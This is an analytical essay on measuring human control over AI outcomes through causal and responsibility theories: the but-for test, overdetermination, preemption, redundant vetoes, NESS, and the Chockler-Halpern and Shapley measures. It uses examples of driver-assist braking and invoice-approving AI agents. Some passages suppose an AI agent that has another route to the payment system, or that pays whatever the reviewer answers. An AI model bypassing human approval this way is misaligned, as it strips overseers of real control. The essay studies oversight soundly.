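# Overdetermination, preemption and redundant human vetoes in measuring human control over AI outcomes

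## How human and AI choices can each settle the same outcome

Human control over an AI system is the extent to which people, and not only the system, determine the outcomes it brings about. Laws and products both depend on claims of such control. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how developers design AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks largely by themselves) to ask the user for approval while they work. Someone will eventually want to know whether the person who oversaw or approved the work made any difference to the outcome.

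The but-for test is the usual way to tell whether a person's choice caused an outcome. It asks whether the outcome would have occurred without that choice. The test is unreliable when a human and an AI system are each enough, alone, to produce the outcome. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian in a car whose automatic emergency brake would have stopped it anyway. The car would have stopped without the driver's braking, and also without the automatic brake, so the test counts neither as a cause, although at least one of them stopped the car. And if responsibility means having had a way to prevent the outcome, a joint decision can leave nobody responsible, which *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls a "responsibility gap".

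### Two agents, four rows

The simplest case of this problem has one human, H, and one AI system, A, and each either acts or does not. A's "choice" requires control only in the thin sense used in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023), which treats any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under that system's control. Calling it a choice does not imply that A has a mind.

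In an either-suffices arrangement, the outcome occurs if H or A acts (a logical OR). In a both-needed arrangement, it occurs only if both act (a logical AND). An agent is pivotal in a given row if changing that agent's choice while holding the other's fixed would change the outcome.

| H acts? | A acts? | Either-suffices: outcome | Who is pivotal | Both-needed: outcome | Who is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
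| no | no | does not occur | H and A | does not occur | neither |
| no | yes | occurs | A | does not occur | H |
| yes | no | occurs | H | does not occur | A |
| yes | yes | occurs | neither | occurs | H and A |

In the bottom row, each agent acts the same way in both arrangements and the outcome occurs in both, but both agents are pivotal in one arrangement and neither is in the other. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives a pair of examples that fit this row. If Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison, neither dose is necessary for his death. If they each give him half a lethal dose, both doses are necessary and neither is sufficient. Most people would call both women causes of his death in either case.

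But-for dependence is pivotality restricted to outcomes that occurred. An outcome depends on an agent's choice in this sense if it would not have occurred had the agent chosen otherwise while all other choices stayed the same. Pivotality also covers cases where the outcome did not occur, such as the top row of the either-suffices arrangement, where either agent could have brought it about but neither did.

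The table also shows that whether H is pivotal depends only on what A does. In the either-suffices arrangement H is pivotal exactly when A stays idle, and in the both-needed arrangement exactly when A acts. H's own choice, and how well H deliberates, make no difference. If pivotality is the only measure of human control, A's behaviour therefore determines the score.

Whether a factor counts as a but-for cause also depends on the available options. In Dyrkolbotn's formal definition, a factor is a but-for cause if the outcome occurred and another available setting of that factor would have prevented it. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole dose, which is enough to kill him. If Julie could have given nothing, she is a but-for cause, since Jane's half alone would not have killed Bob. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, the two halves would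 still have killed him, so neither woman is a but-for cause. Dyrkolbotn finds this unreasonable, because the poison plainly killed Bob in both versions. In general, he finds the test hard to fault when it identifies a cause, but thinks it misses some causes. Before asking whether an AI system was pivotal, one therefore has to settle whether it could have done nothing or only somewhat less.

### A veto has two sides

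Two vetoes over the same action create both arrangements at once, one for each outcome. Suppose an AI agent proposes to pay an invoice, and a human reviewer and an automatic check each have a veto, meaning either can stop the payment alone. The outcome "blocked" is then either-suffices. The payment goes ahead only if both approve, so the outcome "goes ahead" is both-needed.

| Human | Automatic check | Payment | Who is pivotal |
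|---|---|---|---|
| approves | approves | goes ahead | both |
| approves | vetoes | blocked | automatic check |
| vetoes | approves | blocked | human |
| vetoes | vetoes | blocked | neither |

The AgentBound framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a rule of this form. Several authorities judge an agent's proposed action in parallel, and the most restrictive verdict applies. One denial blocks the action, and nobody can override it. The action runs only if the combined verdict is "permit" and the agent has met every attached obligation.

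The human reviewer is pivotal for every payment that goes out but for none that both checks refused. When people praise a safeguard, though, they usually have those refusals in mind.

A reviewer's third option is to do nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their account of human involvement on the effect of this inaction. If the system waits for approval, the human is a "gate", and doing nothing stops the action. If the system proceeds unless the human steps in, the human is a "switch", and doing nothing lets the action go ahead. They conclude that a mandatory sign-off stays causally necessary however routine it becomes, while watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the individual output.

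Whether one accepts the second half of that conclusion depends on the comparison. The output is the same whether a watchful supervisor lets it pass or no supervisor is present. If the same supervisor vetoes it instead, the output changes, which is all that "pivotal" requires. Baum and Laux make the first comparison, and they allow that vigilance still matters because the supervisor would have stopped a defective output. The two-option table is based on the second comparison, so it cannot distinguish a gate from a switch.

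### Together, too late, or not at all

The car stops short of the pedestrian if either the driver brakes or the emergency brake engages. But the table leaves out timing and what triggers what, and the same stop can happen in quite different ways.

Sometimes the driver and the system brake at the same instant, each hard enough to stop the car. This is overdetermination, in which two or more agents each make a choice that would have been enough on its own for the outcome. In Beckers's example, two snipers' bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. He writes this as V = A₁ ∨ A₂, where V is the victim's death and each A is a decision to shoot. Neither sniper could have prevented the death, and Beckers takes it as clear that each is responsible for it.

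Measures that compare one agent's move with an alternative can give the opposite answer, as *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) shows for its metric. The metric scores how much one moving agent, such as a vehicle, reduces the moves open to another, compared with a reference move. In one case, two agents accelerate from either side towards a third that is standing still between them, leaving it no feasible move. Each of the two scores 0, because if either had made its reference move, the other would still have hit the agent in the middle. The paper attributes these scores to overdetermination and leaves such cases to measures of group responsibility.

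If the driver brakes first instead, the system's command comes a fraction of a second later, when the brakes are already fully on, and adds nothing. This is preemption, in which one sufficient choice takes effect and prevents another, which would also have worked, from doing so. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. People readily say that Suzy broke the bottle, yet her throw fails the but-for test because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

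Alternatively, the driver may see the pedestrian early and slow down gently. The gap never shrinks to the distance at which the system brakes, so the backup system issues no command. The encyclopedia's parallel case has two assassins who take aim together. One shoots, and the other sees this and holds fire. Philosophers usually call this early preemption. Unlike the case of the late command, the record here shows that the driver acted and the system did not. That puts the case in the table's third row, where the human alone is pivotal, even though the system would have braked if the driver had not.

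The row records what A did, not what it would have done as a backup. If we hold A's inaction fixed, the driver is pivotal, but if we hold A's rule fixed ("brake when the gap falls to this distance") and let it determine what A does, nobody is. The ordinary but-for test lets the rule determine what A does, which seems the more natural reading for machines because somebody chose and installed the rule. Several formal repairs of the test hold the inaction fixed instead.

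Under this rule, it also matters when a choice is made. Baum and Laux point out that emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but that a person who can adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance shapes its behaviour in advance. That person may have no influence on a particular stop as it happens, but a good deal of influence on whether such stops happen at all.

Authors use these terms differently. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) discusses a broad definition of "overdetermined causation" that covers both causes preempted by another and causes that duplicate another's effect. A narrower usage, with overdetermination for choices that act together and preemption for cases where one choice came too late, is better suited to questions of control because the driver's part in the stop differs between the two. Redundancy can then be the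 general term, with a choice counted as redundant if something else would have secured the same outcome without it.

### Three kinds of rubber stamp

A rubber stamp is an approval that a person gives regardless of what the system proposes, or one that the action would go ahead without. People often use the phrase for a third situation too. The invoice reviewer can illustrate all three.

Suppose first that the reviewer's approval is powerless, meaning that a refusal stops nothing because the agent has another route to the payment system or because nobody reads the refusals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) makes causal power the first condition of effective oversight. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which people ignore the overseer's input by default. Powerless approvals can be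 hard to spot for people inside the process. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following a proposed action from the approval to the lasting change it makes, and checking whether a rejection blocks every path. It reports that its author's own approval queue failed this audit.

Suppose instead that no payment leaves without the reviewer's signature, and the reviewer signs every one unconditionally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls case-by-case approval the strongest but slowest form of human control, and finds that it degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises. This seems to have happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare recipients' reported income between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that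 rewarded the number of notices, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's bulletin *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The bulletin also holds that staff could, in theory, override the system. If so, they were pivotal for each notice that went out.

The boundary between powerless and unconditional approvals can be unclear. In Poland, employment advisers had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but the EDPS reports that local managers in some places discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser whose manager reverses every override has no veto, while one who merely expects trouble for overriding still has a veto but will probably not use it.

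Finally, suppose that the reviewer reads every invoice and refuses the bad ones, and that an automatic rule refuses exactly the same ones. This is a redundant veto, one that stops only what another check would also have stopped. Calling it a rubber stamp is a little unfair, since the reviewer does exercise judgement, but as in the other cases, the same payments would go out without the reviewer.

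| Reviewer's position | Is the reviewer pivotal when a payment goes out? | Is the reviewer pivotal when a payment stops? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerless approval | no | no |
| Unconditional approval | yes | the case never arises |
| Redundant veto | yes | no |

But-for dependence gives full credit to the reviewer who signs without looking, and none to the careful reviewer for the bad invoices he or she caught. But it handles the powerless approval correctly. An office log would not distinguish the three cases, since each paid invoice would have the same entry, a name and a date beside the word "approved".

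The human share of control is the portion of control that each of these reviewers has, or that the driver has in each of the three stops. It is hard to determine partly because asking about it mixes three questions: what the human caused, what the human could have stopped, and whether the outcome responded to the human's reasons. The reviewer who signs everything could have stopped any payment, but none of the payments responded to that reviewer's reasons. The careful reviewer has reasons for refusing bad payments, but those payments would have been stopped even without those refusals.

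The answer matters to anyone who claims that a system is under human control. European data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory human check can satisfy this rule as worded, whereas the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight calls for a person who is prepared and able to intervene. The EDPS says that organisations should not use a human's presence to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A company that reports a human approval for every payment could be describing any of the three reviewers. How much control it has shown depends on whether control means making a difference, contributing to what happened, holding a power across possible cases, or having outcomes that respond to human reasons.

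## The view that control means making a difference

On the difference-making view, a person controls an outcome to the extent that the outcome changes when the person's choice changes. A child turning a toy steering wheel in the back seat has no control over the car, because it goes the same way whatever the child does. Likewise, the invoice reviewer whose refusals stop nothing has no control over the payments, even if they read every line and have an impressive job title.

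On this view, an auditor can also test for control by making the reviewer refuse a batch of dummy invoices and watching whether the money leaves. This is an intervention, in which the auditor sets one choice and lets the rest of the system respond as it normally would. Records alone cannot replace it. With the redundant veto, an automatic rule refuses exactly the invoices that the reviewer refuses, so the reviewer's refusals match the stopped payments perfectly in the log. The auditor has to change a refusal to an approval to find that the payment stops anyway. The test doesn't require the auditor to ask what the reviewer was thinking or whether the software thinks.

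### The graded form

But-for dependence gives a yes or a no. Where outcomes are uncertain, its graded form is a difference between two probabilities:

difference made by H = P(outcome if H acts) − P(outcome if H does not act)

A score of 1 means that H's choice determines whether the outcome occurs, and 0 means that it has no effect on it. A negative score means that acting makes the outcome less likely. That is also control, so the size of the score matters more here than its sign.

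Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base their definition of blameworthiness on this difference, which they write as δ. They compare what an agent did with each alternative the agent had, and set δ to 0 if the alternative would have made the bad outcome at least as likely. In one of their examples, an agent does not pull a lever and six people die. Had the agent pulled it, five would have died anyway, but the sixth would have faced only a 0.2 chance of death. So δ is 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. Because δ is defined for an agent and a particular outcome, using it to measure a reviewer's control requires specifying the outcome.

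They then discount δ for cost. An agent's degree of blameworthiness is the largest value, over the available alternatives, of

δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger N is, the less cost counts. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but we would not usually blame Bob for doing nothing. The discount makes sense for blame. It makes less sense for control, because Tom's survival was in Bob's hands however terrible the price, so a measure of control should stop at δ.

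The probabilities need a similar adjustment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let them reflect what the agent believed or ought to have believed, since a driver who has had several beers may think the trip is safe. A measure of control should instead use probabilities that describe how the system would actually behave.

In the row where H and A both act, the graded form agrees with the earlier verdicts on who is pivotal: each agent scores 0 if either suffices and 1 if both are needed. The table adds a case where nobody is sure what A will do this time. (Averaging over many different cases belongs to a separate view of control, as a standing power.)

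| Arrangement | H's score if A is certain to act | H's score if A acts with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Both-needed | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |

A more reliable AI system therefore lowers the human's score when either agent suffices and raises it when both are needed. The scores also aren't shares, because when both agents are certain to act, the scores add up to 0 in the either-suffices case and 2 in the both-needed case. Dividing each score by the total would give each agent half in the both-needed case, but 0/0 in the either-suffices case.

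### What happens when the AI would have acted anyway

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt δ to decisions that people and AI systems make together. In their main set-up, an AI model judges each case first and decides the ones it is confident about. It flags the rest for a human, who sees both the case and the model's output before deciding. The mixed system's blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of a wrong decision, compared with a human deciding every case alone, reduced to allow for the effort it saves.

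This comparison varies the decision to deploy the AI but never changes the reviewer's answer. So if the score measures anyone's control, it measures the control of whoever decided to deploy the AI.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin assign responsibility for individual errors by asking whether the human alone would have made the same mistake. If the human would not have, the error is "avoidable", and the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible. If the human would have, the error is "inevitable", and the human is responsible if the AI flagged the case. If the AI did not flag it, the AI and the designer are responsible.

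They tried this on 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A stronger image-recognition model stood in for the human doctor, and a weaker one served as the AI. The mixed system's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.831, against 0.896 for the stand-in alone. The mixed system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI had not flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had. The AI and its designers therefore bear responsibility for 156 of the 158 errors.

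In 83 of those 156, though, flagging the case would have made no difference, because the stand-in human would have got it wrong too. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. They hold that the AI should always consider that a human might do better. That is a reasonable rule for designing AI systems, but it assigns responsibility for more than half of the errors for reasons other than the difference the AI made.

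Their other case study is further from measuring difference-making. GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays, and the resulting grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades. They subtract this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. This measures the distance from perfect agreement, so it does not show how much replacing a person with GPT-4 worsened the grading.

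Suppose an AI agent flags a fraudulent invoice, the reviewer approves it, and it is paid. The reviewer would also have approved it without any AI. Under the framework, the error is therefore inevitable and flagged, and the reviewer is responsible. Now suppose the agent was going to pay the invoice at the end of the day whatever the reviewer answered. The reviewer's approval then makes no difference to the payment, but the verdict stays the same, because the human working alone would still have paid and the AI still flagged the case. The framework makes no comparison with the AI acting alone, so it cannot distinguish a reviewer who could have stopped the fraud from one who could not.

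### An outcome that nobody controlled

The main objection to the difference-making view is that it can assign zero control to everything that plainly produced an outcome, as it does when the driver and the emergency brake act at the same instant.

Adding more agents makes this worse. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach a similar result, which they find disconcerting because each fisherman's blameworthiness could be well below the equal share that seems intuitive.

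The zeros are also easy to exploit. If a manufacturer adds an automatic brake to a car, a driver who brakes exactly as before scores 0 instead of 1 for the stops that the new brake would also have made. If a company's reviewer and automatic check both wrongly block a payment, the company could say that neither made a difference, because the other would have blocked the payment anyway. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, call this kind of argument "dodging" and design their measures of responsibility to prevent it.

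Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which no individual is responsible. They worry that voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility after corporate disasters. But duplicate causes do not create a void on their account. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if that person was capable of autonomous action, contributed causally, and had another option that made contributing less likely. For causal contribution they use the NESS test instead of plain counterfactual dependence because it handles overdetermination, counting each of two sufficient causes as a contributor.

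A better test of causation removes the double zero, but there can still be voids, where nobody is responsible for a bad outcome. In one example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither had an option with a smaller chance of missing the other, so neither is responsible for the failure to meet.

### Accepting the zero

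A defender of the view can reply that zero is the right score for control, and that the objection confuses control with blame. If the emergency brake will stop the car whatever the driver does, then whether the car stops is not up to the driver at that moment. Someone who wanted the car to keep moving would learn from the scores that changing the driver's choice alone would not help.

Blame can depend on more than whether someone made a difference. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, and they say that a fisherman with a low blameworthiness score is still part of the cause. Two of Heitzig and Hiller's measures base responsibility on the risk an agent took. In a majority vote between a harmful and an acceptable option, these measures assign full responsibility to everyone who voted for the harmful option,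 even in a landslide, because each of them risked casting the deciding vote. A reviewer can therefore deserve blame for carelessly approving a payment they had no control over.

The reply is more convincing when the outcome is described in detail. The driver may have no control over whether the car stops, but a good deal over how gently it stops. Braham and van Hees make a similar point about a hiring committee choosing between Ben, Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, Charlie is an econometrician, and the vote is a three-way tie that the chairman breaks in Ben's favour. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist but not for its hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

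Braham and van Hees call this "fragmentation", and they prove that any decision procedure with at least three possible outcomes that rules out both voids and fragmentation must be dictatorial, meaning that one agent can force any outcome. If a payment can be made, blocked or held for a query, a reviewer with only a veto is not a dictator, because the veto cannot force the payment through. If the AI agent cannot force every outcome either, and we count it as a participant capable of responsibility, some combination of their choices will produce a void or split responsibility between them by feature. The question of who controlled the outcome as a whole may then have no single answer.

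A drawback of accepting the zero is that individual scores do not distinguish outcomes the human and the AI could have changed together from outcomes they could not have changed at all. If the bank is closed and no payment can go out, each scores 0 for the payment's failure. Each also scores 0 when both have blocked the payment, although they could have let it through by changing both choices.

### Crediting the pair

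The other reply is to apply the but-for test to the human and the AI together. If both had chosen otherwise, the car would not have stopped, so the pair scores 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen the same way, as a single agent whose blameworthiness is close to 1.

Heitzig and Hiller define their measures of responsibility for any group of agents, whether or not its members can communicate. In one of their examples, three walkers together lift a fallen tree off a jogger, although two would have been enough, and none can tell whether the others are really lifting. Three of the measures, including a strict one based on choices that made the outcome certain, assign responsibility to every pair of walkers and to all three together, but to no single walker. The two risk-based measures also assign it to each walker individually. Heitzig and Hiller do not consider it a serious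 problem if no individual is responsible, as long as some group is.

But the pair's score tells us almost nothing about the human's share. The pair also scores 1 in the both-needed arrangement, and even when the reviewer's approval is powerless. Reversing both choices would then stop the payment, but so would reversing the AI agent's choice alone. One remedy is to credit a pair only if neither member could have changed the outcome without the other. The driver and the emergency brake pass this test, and the powerless reviewer and the AI agent fail it. This tells us whether the human belongs to the group that controlled the outcome, but it does not tell us how much of the control was the human's. (Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility turns the number of other changes required into a score, and it belongs with the view that control means contributing.)

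Heitzig and Hiller's approach rules out dividing the pair's score by two. All their measures satisfy a condition under which a group's score stays the same if one member takes over another's decisions, so the number of members cannot affect the score.

Friedenberg and Halpern do divide the group's blame, using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. To calculate it, one adds the agents to the group one at a time, records how much each raises the group's score on joining, and averages this over every possible order. It is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the whole group's blame, renaming the agents changes nothing, and an agent who adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share there. If we ignore costs and assume that everyone knows what the others will do, the method gives these results for a human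 and an AI:

| Situation | Human alone | AI alone | Pair | Human's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices, both act | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both-needed, both act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Human's approval is powerless, AI pays | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the human adds 0 when joining first and 1 when joining second, which averages to a half. The powerless reviewer scores 0, as it should. But the first two arrangements get the same score, a half, which follows from the condition about renaming because the human and the AI have interchangeable positions in each. The calculation therefore gives someone who doubts that the driver and the brake have equal control no reason to change their mind.

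A member's share of the blame can also depend on how costly it would be to change their vote. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example of a seven-member committee that fails to pass a bill, two members hold the same beliefs, but changing their vote would cost the first 2000 and the second 500. The whole group's blameworthiness is about 0.390 in both calculations, while the first member's share is about 0.073 and the second's about 0.120. The lower cost may be a good reason to assign the second member more blame, but it does not show that their vote had more effect.

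Some philosophers doubt that such divisions always make sense. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the way its ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a fixed part of it. They think he would reject the condition that individual shares must add up to the group's total.

The pair can be credited only if the emergency brake also counts as an agent. If its program makes choices, as the two-agent table assumes, the brake and the driver form a group that scores 1. If the brake is only a mechanism, the driver is the sole agent and scores 0. Under Heitzig and Hiller's conditions, a person's own score is the same whether an outside influence is somebody's choice or an unpredictable event, so the driver's score cannot show whether the brake is an agent.

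### Two fires

Courts ordinarily use the but-for test too, and it causes difficulty when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a fire started by sparks from a locomotive merged with a second fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire would have destroyed it alone. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, reasoning that otherwise two wrongdoers could each avoid liability by blaming the other. It added that the result would be different if the second fire had come from a natural cause. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), also about merged fires, the Minnesota Supreme Court had already accepted that a railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage.

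The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of US law that courts often follow, keeps the but-for test as the general rule and makes an exception for multiple sufficient causes. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a factual cause of the physical harm at the same time, each one "is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". The official commentary applies this even when the competing cause is innocent, which removes the limit in *Kingston*. The words "at the same time" exclude an act whose effect would have come only after the harm was done.

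The reason given in *Kingston* concerns wrongdoers escaping liability, so it supports the first reply more than it supports any claim about control. A court can hold a person liable for harm that would have happened without that person's act. Suppose a driver and a car's steering software both turn the car towards a cyclist at the same moment, and either command alone would have caused the same injury. Under the Restatement's rule, each command is a factual cause. If the driver and the manufacturer were both at fault and the court held them jointly and severally liable, the cyclist could recover the full amount from either one. Whichever one paid could then try to recover part of it from the other, and a court would need to work out their shares only at that point.

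## The view that control means contributing to what happened

On the contribution view, a person controls an outcome to the extent that their choice helped produce it, even if it would have happened anyway. When the driver and the emergency brake act at the same instant, both get credit on this view, while neither does on the difference-making view. The Restatement similarly treats each of two merging fires as a cause of the whole loss. Defenders of the contribution view have to explain what "helped produce" means when the but-for test fails, and how much credit each contributor gets.

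### Necessary to something sufficient

This view usually starts from the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under the test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Beckers turns this into three requirements. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. The candidate must belong to a set of actual conditions that guarantees the outcome, whatever happens outside the set. The rest of that set must not guarantee the outcome on its own.

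The driver's braking is enough to stop the car, so a set containing only that braking is sufficient. Removing the braking leaves an empty set, which is not sufficient, so the driver's braking is a cause. The emergency brake is a cause for the same reason. In the both-needed arrangement, the sufficient set contains H's choice and A's choice, and removing either one makes it insufficient, so H and A are both causes.

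The test correctly excludes the powerless approval, because every set that guarantees the payment contains the AI agent's decision to pay, which is enough without the reviewer's signature. The test also separates two cases that get the same individual difference-making scores. If the bank is closed, the payment fails whatever anyone chooses, so neither veto is a cause. If the bank is open and both the reviewer and the automatic check refuse, each refusal is a cause.

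Felsenthal and Machover (2008) point out in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility* that the other conditions in the set must also have actually held. In their example, Ms Borgia poisons Giovanni's mushrooms and his wine, and either would kill him. He eats, drinks and dies, and his eating and his drinking are both causes. If she forgets to poison the wine, his drinking is no longer a cause, because the wine was not deadly. Similarly, in a company where it takes two refusals to block a payment, if one reviewer refuses, a colleague approves, and the payment then fails because of a wrong account number, the refusal did not contribute to the failure.

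### Looking for a contingency

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for question but allowed it to be asked under altered circumstances. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) says that A is roughly a cause of B if B depends on A under some contingency, meaning some supposed change in the other facts. In the contingency where the emergency brake does not engage, the car stops if the driver brakes and hits the pedestrian otherwise, so the driver's braking is a cause of the car's stopping. The emergency brake is also a cause, because the car's stopping depends on it in the contingency where the driver does not brake. A powerless approval is not a cause of the payment, because the payment does not depend on it under any contingency.

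This definition alone would be too generous, because a clever choice of contingency can make almost anything look like a cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore require that, while A keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs in the contingency even if any of the variables on the route from A to the outcome return to their actual values. Under this requirement, the second thrower in the rock-throwing example does not count as a cause, provided that the model records whose rock hit. They also require the cause to contain nothing superfluous, so a driver's braking and humming do not together count as the cause of a stop.

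In 2015 Halpern narrowed the contingencies that the definition allows. One may now hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but may not suppose that they were different. This changes the result for the driver and the emergency brake. Changing the driver's choice alone does not prevent the stop, and holding the emergency brake's action fixed only makes the stop more certain. Changing both choices does prevent it, so the cause is the pair, and each choice is part of it. Beckers notes that Halpern repeatedly suggests counting any such part as a cause.

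The difference-making view needed a condition on which pairs it credits, and the ban on superfluous members supplies one. The powerless reviewer and the AI agent are not a joint cause of a payment, because the AI agent's decision is already a cause by itself. Unlike the NESS test, the revision also distinguishes the both-needed arrangement, where H's choice is a cause by itself, from the either-suffices arrangement, where it is only part of a cause.

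Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) apply Halpern's definition of causality to teams in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. They write a team's plan as a set of equations, then work out which agents caused a failure and how responsible each one is. A human and an AI system that divide a task between them can be modelled the same way.

### Counting the changes

Contingencies can be near to the facts or far from them, and Chockler and Halpern use the distance as a score:

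degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. If no such changes exist, the score is 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters and two candidates. In an 11–0 vote, one voter's change of mind would alter the result only if five of the other ten had already switched, making the vote 6–5. So k, the number of other votes that must change, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. The five losing voters score 0. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter would score 1/501.

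The driver and the emergency brake each score 1/2, because it takes one change, supposing that the other stayed idle, to make the stop depend on either one. In the both-needed arrangement, the outcome already depends on each, so each scores 1. These scores are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 1 in the first case, 2 in the second and 11/6 in the 11–0 vote.

If a reviewer and three automatic checks all refuse a payment, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because the other three would have to approve before any one refusal mattered. With n vetoes used at once, each scores 1/n. The reviewer's score falls because there are more backups, so the fall isn't a bad sign. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If a system must reach some condition at least once and does so in three separate states, each state scores 1/3, and the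 system can survive the failure of any two. Engineers who want a robust system should avoid components with high scores. If a regulator required a high human score for every blocked payment, systems would therefore need to have fewer backups.

An agent's degree of responsibility depends on the actual situation, whatever the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent expected beforehand, or should have expected, averaged over the situations the agent considered possible. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

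The same averaging works for a reviewer who vetoes a payment when the automatic check has a 0.9 chance of vetoing it as well:

0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

The difference-making score for the same veto is only 0.1. Adding one reliable backup can reduce the human's difference-making score almost to zero, but it can reduce their contribution score by at most half.

Software complicates this measure because it can repeat its own actions. Imagine an AI agent that submits three orders for the same invoice, any of which would get it paid. The payment would depend on a given order only if the other two had not gone through, so each order scores 1/3, although only the AI agent had anything to do with the payment. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) changes the definition so that an agent's score no longer depends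 on how many of its own actions the contingency contains. Without the change, an agent could reduce its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes in the contingency. With it, an agent that alone had full control over the outcome scores 1.

### Counting the coalitions

Felsenthal and Machover also measure responsibility in votes, but they count combinations of voters where Chockler and Halpern count changes. A winning coalition is a set of voters whose "yes" votes are enough to pass a proposal. A voter is critical in it if the coalition would lose without that voter. Their measure takes all the winning coalitions that one can form from the people who actually voted "yes", and asks in what fraction of them the voter is critical. Treating "act" as a "yes" vote gives these results for H when H and A both act:

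| Arrangement | Winning coalitions | H is critical in | H's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-suffices | {H}, {A}, {H, A} | {H} | 1/3 |
| Both-needed | {H, A} | {H, A} | 1 |

The formula comes from the sociologist James Coleman, who called it "the power to prevent action". It gives the probability that the voter could have prevented the outcome, given that the outcome occurred and assuming that every combination of votes was equally likely beforehand. That assumption reflects a lack of information about how people vote, and Felsenthal and Machover describe the measure as a benchmark for cases where nothing else is known. A company with a year of logs has much better information about how often its automatic check refuses a payment.

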